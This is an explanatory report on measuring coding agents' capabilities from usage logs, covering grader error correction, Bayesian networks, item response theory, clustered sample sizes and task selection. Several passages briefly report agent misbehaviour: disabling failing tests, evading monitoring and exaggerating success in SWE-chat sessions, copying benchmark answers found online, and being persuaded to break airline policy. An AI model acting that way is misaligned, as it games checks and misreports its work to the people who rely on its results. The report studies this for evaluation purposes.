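The Physics Playground matrix also had two difficulty ratings for each level, one for the physics and one for the game mechanics. Bugs could have similar ratings, one for how hard the fault is to diagnose and one for how awkward the project is to build and run.

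### What else each signal reflects

Only the third row of the matrix uses test results directly. Evaluators of coding agents also use the edits users keep, users' corrections and ratings, and a language model's judgments. Each of these partly reflects something other than the agent's skill.

**Tests passed.** Test results are easy to collect and closely tied to the repair, but they depend on how good the tests are. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others were merely badly written. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR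 doesn't regard the result as a limit on their capability. Tests can also be too strict, like the one that required `get_annotation`. OpenAI attributes this to programmers writing tests to check one specific change.

The share of code that users keep depends partly on how closely they check it. In the SWE-chat sessions where agents wrote practically all the code, users kept more of it, but Baumann and colleagues also found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. This suggests that users kept more at least partly because they checked less. The share also depends on how it is defined. Baumann and colleagues' figure of 59.4% counts code that the agent wrote and later replaced itself as wasted. Without that rule, the share is 65.4%.

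A user's correction shows dissatisfaction, but the user may have changed their mind about the goal. The absence of a correction is harder to interpret. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original 2024-era responses with those of newer models, failures became much rarer but most were still invisible. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. An agent used by experts could therefore look worse simply because they notice more of its mistakes.

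User ratings have the weaknesses of other self-reports. Wang and colleagues note that people tend to give answers that make them look good, interpret questions differently, and may not know themselves well enough to answer. In their study, students' ratings of their own persistence were almost unrelated to the persistence they showed in Physics Playground. A programmer has less reason to inflate an agent's rating, but users may differ on what counts as "good" or "excellent", and a user who can't recognize a faulty repair may rate it highly.

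**A language model's judgment.** A language model can grade every session and look for behavior that the other signals don't show, such as whether the agent revised its diagnosis after a failed test. But it usually sees only the transcript, and it makes mistakes. Baumann and colleagues tested several models against expert labels before choosing their graders. Human ratings of 100 sessions averaged 78.3 out of 100, fairly close to the model's average of 73.2 for the whole dataset. The ratings could still disagree on individual sessions, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalog, the model grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

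### Correcting for grader error

If evaluators know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can correct the rate it reports. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The grader flags some real cases and some false ones, so on average

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

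Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The correction requires the grader to do better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

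Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 reports that an agent disabled a failing test in 2% of sessions. The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 sessions, the agent would have disabled a test in about 112. The grader would catch 101 of these and wrongly flag 99 others, so about half of its 200 flags would be false. Even a false positive rate of 1% produces many false flags when almost none of the sessions contain the behavior.

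With the observed rate still at 2% and sensitivity at 0.90, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | 51% |
| 0.995 | 1.7% | 75% |
| 0.999 | 2.1% | 95% |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labeled examples. If people check 1,000 innocent sessions and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, the estimated specificity is 0.99, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.006. From that margin alone, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.8%. With very few labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labeled examples for estimating specificity on one catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

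Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which Transluce, an AI research organization, found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. A grader that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sessions could produce similar numbers even if neither behavior ever occurred. When a behavior is rare, it is usually best for people to read every flagged session and remove the false flags. They also need to check a sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how many real cases the grader missed.

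For common behaviors, grader error tends to make agents look more alike. Suppose a grader identifies successful repairs with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and reports success rates of 80% and 60% for two agents. The corrected rates are about 83% and 50%, so the gap is 33 points instead of 20. Lee and colleagues show that such a grader overstates success when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is higher. They calculate that, in one typical case, about 200 labeled examples would bring the uncertainty for such a grader below 10 percentage points. That is precise enough for common successes, but far too imprecise for a behavior that occurs in 1% of sessions.

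The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the labeled examples as on the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs to estimate how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two reviewers had made similar points, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the labeled pairs did, so the researchers had to assume that the grader's error rates were the same for them. Comparing agents raises the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that evaluators can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the grader errs equally often on each. The company should therefore label some sessions from every agent it compares, and label more whenever the grader changes.

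Human graders make errors too. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only about 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. This is the same correction with sensitivity 0.68 and specificity 1, so it assumes maintainers never approve a bad change.

### Grading how much time an agent saved

Time saved is especially hard to score, because the log doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced that by about 80%.

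To check the estimates, they reworded the instructions and repeated the estimates on 1,800 conversations. The results correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, which is good evidence of reliability but not of validity. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. Its estimates correlated with the real times at 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

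The second check is more informative, but it tests only the estimates of time without AI, and only for software tasks. Claude also estimated how long people spent with AI, but it could not see work they did after the conversation, such as checking or fixing its answers. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of task than for showing that people save 80% of their time.

In February 2026, METR tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It measured the time each person spent working with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. One language model summarized the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. The ratio of the two times ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

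METR considers these ratios a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. People choose tasks they expect AI to do well and take on optional work they would otherwise have skipped. In one small sample, this optional work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Staff also tend to do tasks they specialize in, so they would have needed less time than a typical engineer. And if someone works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the overall gain is only 2.5 times. The person with the highest ratio often ran more than two agents at once, but METR can't tell whether this produced more valuable work.

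METR checked GPT-5's estimates against only 34 human ones. They were usually within a factor of two to three, with a correlation of 0.83. This isn't directly comparable to Claude's 0.46, because Tamkin and McCrory compared Claude's estimates with measured times rather than with other estimates. METR also told GPT-5 to treat a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, and didn't separately test how well it recognized success. Many failures pass without comment in chatbot conversations, so this rule probably inflates the ratios, although METR's staff may notice more errors than most users do.

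### Whether better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary

So far the logs have come mainly from ordinary use, but logs from fixed tests can be scored too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues for this using τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones where more capable agents did worse. After checking the tasks by hand, they found faults in 25 of the 50. In some, the required answer contradicted the airline's written policy. Others had ambiguous instructions, database errors or grading errors.

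Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score was the estimated share of tasks that an agent would complete five times in a row. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so excluding them was bound to roughly double the average. The exclusion is justified only if the tasks were really faulty. Researchers at Amazon reviewed them separately and agreed on 41 of the 50, which is reassuring.

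The paper accepts that better benchmarks could, in theory, make log analysis unnecessary, but argues that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The airline example only partly supports this argument, because designers could have caught many of the faults by comparing the answer key with the policy before testing any agent. Better support comes from cases where agents browsing the web found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Designers can block such a shortcut once they know about it, but someone usually has to find it in the logs first.

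Logs can also show differences that don't appear in a score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the corrected benchmark, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often. This result comes from only 13 tasks. A new benchmark could also measure persuasion directly, but that is a much weaker objection to using logs from live use, where there is usually no answer key to improve.

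The more serious objection is that log analysis relies on language-model graders, which themselves need to be evaluated. The researchers argue that spotting a particular behavior in a transcript is easier than completing the task, but their own results show why people still have to check the graders' output. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified by hand, for a sensitivity of 0.92 but a specificity of only 0.52. That is accurate enough for choosing which tasks to inspect, but reporting GPT-5's count as the result would have put the share of faulty tasks at 70% instead of 50%.

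## Combining scored evidence into a capability estimate

For each bug report, the company has scored whether the agent reproduced the fault, located it, repaired it and checked the repair. It now has to turn these scores into an estimate of what the agent can do. This can be as simple as counting correct answers, which Shute and colleagues accept as a statistical model when there is only one competency. For games and simulations, the most common choice is a Bayesian network, according to a review that Rahimi and colleagues cite. They recommend these networks partly because experts can supply the first version and data can refine it later.

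### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In an assessment, some of the variables are competencies and the others are observables. A *conditional probability table* gives the probability of each level of a variable for every combination of levels of the variables that point to it. In Physics Playground, an arrow runs from physics understanding to force and motion, with this table:

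| Physics understanding | Force and motion: low | Force and motion: medium | Force and motion: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A player with a medium understanding of physics therefore has a 56% chance of being high on force and motion. The table comes from *An Elicitation Tool for Conditional Probability Tables (CPT) for Physics Playground* by Almond, Tingir and colleagues (2017). They placed the levels of physics understanding on a bell-curve scale and assumed that physics understanding explains 80% of the variation in force and motion. They then shifted the results up by half a standard deviation, which makes force and motion somewhat easier than physics as a whole.

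The same table can also be used to infer a player's physics understanding from their level on force and motion. Suppose the three levels of physics understanding are equally likely at first. If a player is low on force and motion, the probability that they are low on physics rises from 0.33 to 0.96. If they are high on force and motion, the probability that they are high on physics rises only to 0.62, because many players with medium physics understanding are also high on force and motion.

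Evidence about one skill can also change the estimate of another. Shute and Moore (2017), in *Consistency and Validity in Game-Based Stealth Assessment*, describe a player who solved one level twice, earning a silver trophy with a lever and a gold one with a pendulum. The network changed its estimates for levers and pendulums, then for energy and angular momentum, and finally for ramps and springboards, although neither solution used a ramp or a springboard.

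In a network for the coding agent, evidence about locating faults could similarly change the estimate for repairing them. This helps when a sub-skill has few observations, but only if the skills are correlated in AI systems as they are in programmers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that language models can differ systematically in which questions they do better on, even after allowing for overall performance. The company should therefore check any such link against data from several agents.

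The probabilities in the physics table are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The modeling team drafted them, and Almond and colleagues report that their physics expert mostly "rubber stamped" the draft. They concluded that experts need training in this kind of reasoning and give better feedback when they have two alternatives to compare. Rahimi and Shute (2023), in *Stealth assessment*, later scored 263 students with the original values and expected that refining those values with the students' data would improve the estimates.

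### One update in full

Suppose the company thinks the agent's repair skill has a 30% chance of being high, a 50% chance of being medium and a 20% chance of being low. It expects a high-skill agent to repair a typical bug 85% of the time, a medium-skill agent 55% and a low-skill agent 25%. The agent then repairs one bug and fails on the next.

To update after each result, the company multiplies the current probability of each level by the chance of that result at that level. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

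| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 | |
| Product | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.050 | 0.580 |
| **After one success** | **0.44** | **0.47** | **0.09** | **1** |
| Chance of failure | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | |
| Product | 0.066 | 0.213 | 0.065 | 0.344 |
| **After a success and a failure** | **0.19** | **0.62** | **0.19** | **1** |

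The failure offsets most of the evidence from the success and makes a medium level more likely than before. The estimate would be the same if the failure had come first.

Two observations are too few for a decision about overnight repairs, but a reporting rule can hide this. Shute and Moore summarize the three probabilities as a single number, the probability of high minus the probability of low, and count 0.34 or more as mastery. By that rule, the agent's score of 0.35 after one success counts as mastery of repair. After the failure its score is 0, the same as for an agent that is equally likely to be high or low and certainly not medium. Shute and Moore also ask for more evidence when at least two of the three gaps between the probabilities are 0.15 or less. In this example, the starting probabilities don't meet that condition, so the rule wouldn't call for more evidence even before the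 agent has done anything. Almond and colleagues suggest three to six observations per competency, which may be enough to choose a hint for a student but not to let an agent change code unsupervised.

The calculation also assumes the company knows whether each repair succeeded. If it relies on a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the grader will report some failures as successes. The chances of a reported success are then 0.81, 0.63 and 0.45, and one reported success raises the probability of a high level to only 0.38 instead of 0.44.

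### Tasks that need more than one skill

A successful repair depends on both locating the fault and correcting it, so its table needs a rule for combining the two skills. Rahimi and colleagues describe three possible rules:

- A task is *conjunctive* if it requires every skill. An agent that can't find a fault can't repair it, however well it writes code.
- A task is *disjunctive* if any one of the skills is enough. An agent might locate a fault either by running the program and watching its behavior or by reasoning from the code alone.
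- A task is *compensatory* if strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another.

Almond and colleagues used the compensatory rule for energy, which depends on physics understanding and on force and motion. A player who is high on physics understanding and low on force and motion has a 0.66 probability of being medium on energy, the same as a player who is medium on both. The first player would probably be low on energy under a conjunctive rule and probably high under a disjunctive rule.

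The choice of rule affects how to explain bug-fixing failures. Suppose an agent locates 90% of faults and correctly repairs 60% of those it locates. Out of 100 bugs, it fixes 54, fails to find the fault in 10, and makes a bad repair in 36, so improving its ability to locate faults would help relatively little. When the user has already named the faulty function, only repair skill matters, so the company may need a separate table for those bugs.

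### Difficulty and discrimination

The example used one set of success chances for every bug, but bugs vary. Shute and Moore built 74 networks for an earlier version of Physics Playground, one for each level, because the levels differed in *difficulty* (how much ability a task requires) and *discrimination* (how sharply the chance of success rises with ability).

The table below starts from the same probabilities as before (0.30, 0.50 and 0.20) and shows how one result on each kind of bug would change them. Each cell lists the probabilities of high, medium and low, in that order.

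| Kind of bug | Chances of success | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.85, 0.55, 0.25 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Easy | 0.99, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.32, 0.50, 0.18 | 0.05, 0.43, 0.52 |
| Hard | 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.69, 0.29, 0.02 | 0.22, 0.54, 0.24 |
| Poorly discriminating | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.50, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.51, 0.22 |

Fixing an easy bug is almost no evidence of skill, but failing to fix one is strong evidence against it. The opposite is true for a hard bug. Neither result means much if the bug doesn't separate skilled from unskilled agents well, such as when its hidden test requires a lucky guess at a name.

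The company can rate a bug's difficulty before an agent attempts it, as two raters did for each level of Physics Playground. They rated the game mechanics on features such as the number of obstacles between the ball and the balloon and the precision the solution required. The sum of the game mechanics and physics ratings correlated at 0.60 with the average time players took to solve a level. For bugs, the raters could consider how many components interact and how much the bug report leaves out.

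### Item response theory and plain success rates

*Item response theory* (IRT) estimates difficulty and ability together, from the results of many test-takers on many tasks. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) describes its common two-parameter model, in which the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is discrimination and σ is the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 62% if a is 0.5 and 88% if a is 2. The simpler Rasch model gives every task the same discrimination. Almond's *An IRT-Based Parameterization for Conditional Probability Tables* shows how to fill in a Bayesian network's tables with IRT curves.

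A plain success rate counts every task equally, so it can mislead when agents receive different tasks. Suppose two agents each fix 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones. If the first receives 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones, it fixes 80% overall. If the second receives 20 easy bugs and 80 hard ones, it fixes 50%. IRT can correct for this, though the company could also just report separate rates for easy and hard bugs. When every agent attempts the same tasks, the Rasch model ranks the agents exactly as the success rate does.

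IRT also needs data that live logs rarely contain. Estimating how hard a particular bug is requires many agents to try it, but in ordinary use one agent usually fixes it and nobody tries it again. Small samples are a problem even on benchmarks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

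The estimates may not carry over to new conditions either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same benchmark questions in several languages. A question's discrimination in one language was almost unrelated to its discrimination in another, with an average correlation of about 0.10. A bug's discrimination might likewise change when a user describes it differently.

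| Method | Main assumption | When it is a good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The logged bugs resemble those the decision is about | Predicting what share of next month's bugs one agent will fix |
| Item response theory | One ability explains the results, and a task is equally hard for all agents of the same ability | Comparing agents that attempted different tasks of known difficulty |
| Bayesian network | The links between skills, and their probabilities, are roughly right | Finding which sub-skill causes the failures |

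For overnight repairs, the company may need only the agent's success rate on bugs that arrived with no further help, provided the overnight bugs will be similar. A network is worthwhile if the company wants to know which bugs to keep from the agent or what a developer should improve.

### One agent with many users

Physics Playground bases each student's estimate on that student's own play. The company's single agent may serve hundreds of programmers at once, so the company can base one estimate on thousands of sessions.

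Students also learn as they play, so their early results go out of date. An agent with a fixed model, a fixed harness and no memory between sessions doesn't learn like this, so the company can pool a whole month of results. If the agent keeps notes on earlier sessions or the developer updates it, its old results can go out of date too.

The simple forms of all three methods assume that results are independent once ability and task difficulty are taken into account, which is often false in logs. Shute and Moore point out that a player's actions in a game depend on earlier ones, unlike separate questions on a test. Commands in a coding session also depend on earlier ones, so the company should not count each command as independent evidence.

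Sessions from the same user are also alike, because they tend to involve the same project and habits and similar bugs. Suppose ten successful sessions are ten versions of one typical bug. If the company treats them as independent, it raises the probability of a high repair level from 0.30 to 0.98. If it counted them as a single success, it would raise the probability only to 0.44.

### How much 10,000 sessions are worth

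Survey statisticians correct for such similarity with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of sessions per user. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between users. Dividing the total number of sessions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

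With 10,000 sessions from 500 users, the average number of sessions per user, m, is 20. If the correlation between outcomes from the same user, ρ, is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the sessions provide as much information as about 3,450 independent ones. For a success rate of 80%, accounting for this correlation increases the 95% margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

More sessions from the same users add little. Another 10,000 sessions from the same 500 users would raise the effective sample size only to about 4,080, while 10,000 from 500 new users would raise it to about 6,900. No number of sessions from the original 500 users could raise it above 5,000.

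The value of ρ matters a great deal, and it varies widely:

- *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that only 1.6% of the variation in ratings of an AI health coach lay between users, but it had just seven users.
- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were worth 407 independent ones.
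- Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can accept or reject. About 39% of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve lay between projects, even after he allowed for the agent, the size of the change and other known differences.

With 20 sessions per user, the corresponding effective sample sizes would be:

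| ρ | Design effect | 10,000 sessions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 1.3 | about 7,670 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | about 3,450 |
| 0.258 | 5.9 | about 1,690 |
| 0.39 | 8.4 | about 1,190 |

Russo's figure is the closest to coding work, but it concerns waiting times in different projects, not successful repairs for different users. The company should estimate ρ from its own scores.

The average number of sessions per user can also be misleading when a few people produce much of the log. If 10 of the 500 users produced half of the 10,000 sessions, then with ρ at 0.1 the overall success rate would be about as precise as a rate from 380 independent sessions. Averaging each user's results first would reduce the influence of these 10 people, but it would estimate success for a typical user instead of a typical session.

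Public datasets have the same weakness. One part of the data behind *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* contains 5,785 sessions from 198 projects, equivalent to about 1,500 independent sessions if ρ is 0.1. Filtering can leave far fewer. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 8,866 sessions and kept 206, from 13 developers. Each session had to be replayable and contain substantial code changes, and each developer had to have at least three such tasks.

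*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the effective sample size is an approximation. An analyst can instead use a multilevel model, which adds a term for each user, or calculate *clustered standard errors* directly from the scores. Even these can understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, so a company with 20 programmers should be cautious however many sessions they produce.

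Results on fixed tests can be correlated too, since several questions often share one passage or template. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this correlation roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. The score was therefore only about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

If the same users try both agents, differences between users affect both, and the company can compare the two agents' results for each user. *Who Gets Named* gave every prompt to all four of its models, and notes that applying the design effect to comparisons between them would correct in the wrong direction. If each user tries only one agent, the full correction still applies.

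### Estimating reliability

Rahimi and colleagues suggest using the *split-half* method to check how consistent a stealth assessment is. The evaluator divides the game's levels into two halves, scores every player on each half and calculates the correlation, r, between the two sets. Because the whole game contains twice as much evidence as either half, the evaluator then adjusts the correlation upward with a standard formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.60 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.75 for the whole game.

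*Cronbach's alpha* is a related measure that doesn't depend on a particular split, but it assumes all the tasks measure the same construct. Rahimi and colleagues recommend the omega coefficient for assessments that measure several constructs.

These methods are awkward to use when people choose their own tasks. Shute and Moore's players could attempt any of the 74 levels, so few had results on the same set. The researchers calculated an alpha of 0.87 from 29 levels that 110 of the 168 players had solved. That alpha is high, but the calculation leaves out many players and most of the hard levels. Performance on easy levels correlated at 0.77 with performance on medium levels but only 0.53 with performance on hard ones. Good results on easy bugs may likewise be a poor guide to results on hard ones.

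A correlation needs several test-takers, so it can't be calculated for a single agent. The company could instead estimate the agent's success rate from half of its users and check how well that predicts the rate for the other half. It should divide the log by user rather than by session, because otherwise the same people's projects and habits would appear in both halves and make the estimate look more consistent than it is. With several agents, it could also check whether the two halves rank them in the same order.

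### What statistics cannot repair

Rahimi and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks affects accuracy more than the statistical model does, comparing the tasks to the first decimal place and the model to the second. They write that "no amount of statistical modeling can save the assessment" if the tasks don't provide the right evidence.

Suppose the company's log contains only clear reports of simple bugs, which high and medium agents both fix 95% of the time and low agents fix 40% of the time. A long run of successes will rule out the low level. But the high level started at a probability of 0.30 and the medium level at 0.50, and no result changes the ratio between them. The probability of a high level will settle at 0.375 and stay there, even after 10,000 sessions.

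A small mistake in the table could make this worse. Suppose an expert guesses that agents at the high level fix 96% of simple bugs, when the true figure is 95% for both levels, and the company's agent happens to fix 9,600 out of 10,000. The network would compute a probability above 99.99% that the agent's level is high. With only 3,450 sessions and the same success rate, the probability would still be about 97%. A one-point error in the table can therefore determine the result in a large log, though it hardly matters in a game that yields a handful of observations per competency.

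## Covering capabilities when users choose the tasks

Users of a coding agent bring the work they want done, so even a very large log of that work can leave some skills untested. A game designer has more control, and could build harder levels if players had solved only easy ones. In the game Physics Playground, according to Rahimi and colleagues, evidence about Newton's second law requires a level where the player can change an object's mass.

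### The task and assembly models after deployment

A game designer uses the task model to specify and build tasks, choosing their features deliberately. With a log of ordinary use, the company can instead use the model to classify tasks that users have already brought. It can record whether each bug report was complete, how many components the fault involved and whether the user named a file.

Letting users choose the tasks limits the assembly model more. Physics Playground can group its levels by competency and keep giving a player levels from one group until it has enough evidence that the player has or hasn't mastered the competency, or until no levels are left. The company can't make its programmers encounter more hard bugs, but it can set a minimum number of each kind in advance and check the log against it. Rahimi and colleagues advise against reporting scores, at least without strong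 warnings, for players who finished only 3 of 25 planned levels. The same caution applies to an agent with only three hard bugs in its log.

Suppose the company wants at least 30 unaided attempts at each kind of bug, and its programmers estimate what will arrive overnight:

| Kind of bug | Unaided attempts in the log | Expected share of overnight bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear report, one cause | 640 | 50% |
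| Clear report, interacting causes | 45 | 20% |
| Incomplete report, one cause | 12 | 20% |
| Incomplete report, interacting causes | 0 | 10% |

The log has plenty of evidence about half of the overnight work and none about a tenth of it. Even if the company knew the success rates for the first three kinds of work exactly, its forecast for the whole night would still have a range of 10 percentage points.

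Much larger logs have gaps too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Published figures can also leave out tasks that users did attempt. To protect privacy, Anthropic excludes groups of actions that come from too few customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how the company's own researchers use agents, omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its chart of success rates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing task was never tried or was too rare to publish.

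### Why tasks go unattempted

The fact that an agent hasn't attempted a task is not evidence that it can't do it. In the Bayesian calculation for repair skill, a bug that the agent never receives doesn't change the probabilities, which stay at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20.

The reason users don't give an agent a task can be evidence of its ability, though. If programmers stopped giving the agent hard bugs after watching it fail on several, the lack of later attempts is evidence about its skill. A lack of payment bugs is not, if company policy keeps agents away from payment code. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) cites research proposing that motivation, difficulty, risk and trust determine which tasks people will hand to AI. A programmer might keep a bug because it is interesting to fix, or because a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the agent could fix it.

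Success rates in ordinary logs are probably too high because users choose the tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so a high success rate doesn't show how well AI would do on the tasks they keep for themselves. A single impressive success is still evidence of capability, because it shows that the agent can do the task under at least some conditions.

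METR (2026) encountered selection in the opposite direction in its experiment on developer productivity, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

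The missing tasks were therefore ones where AI would probably have helped most. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown. Random assignment couldn't remove the bias, because developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. Saving AI for the work it does best would lower the measured speedup in this experiment but raise the success rate in an ordinary log, so evaluators have to work out the direction of the bias for each study.

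Dangerous abilities are harder to observe in ordinary use, because most users have no reason to ask for them and safeguards may stop those who do. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 agent actions. The group of actions with the highest average risk involved hiding code that steals access keys inside software features that look legitimate. Anthropic suspects that many such actions were evaluations, in which case the best evidence of dangerous ability in the log came from people running tests. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring about how customers were using the model but doesn't rule out that it could do more harm for someone with other aims.

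### How long users let an agent work

Users also choose how much freedom to give an agent. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, used millions of interactions from its public interface and from Claude Code. For Claude Code, it measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

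Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It gives two main reasons. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' growing trust or ambition played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

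An overhang is plausible, but neither argument establishes one. Anthropic improves the product daily, and steady improvements to the harness could also produce smooth growth. New models came out during the months when its staff intervened less, so capability and freedom may have risen together with no gap between them. A direct test would be to let the agent run longer on randomly chosen tasks and check whether the results get worse.

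Turn length also depends on how people supervise. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A short turn can therefore result from a cautious user, an easy task or an agent that was right to ask a question.

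Anthropic contrasts its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. It also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by how long a task takes a human expert. METR gives an agent a fixed set of tasks, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The curve is equivalent to

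P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 12 minutes.

| | Turn length in Claude Code | METR's time horizon |
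|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How long the agent runs before it stops | How long a human would need for the task |
| Who chooses the tasks | Users | METR |
| Role of success | Counts turns whether or not they succeed | Finds the task length with 50% predicted success |
| Effect of a faster model with the same skill | Turns get shorter | None |

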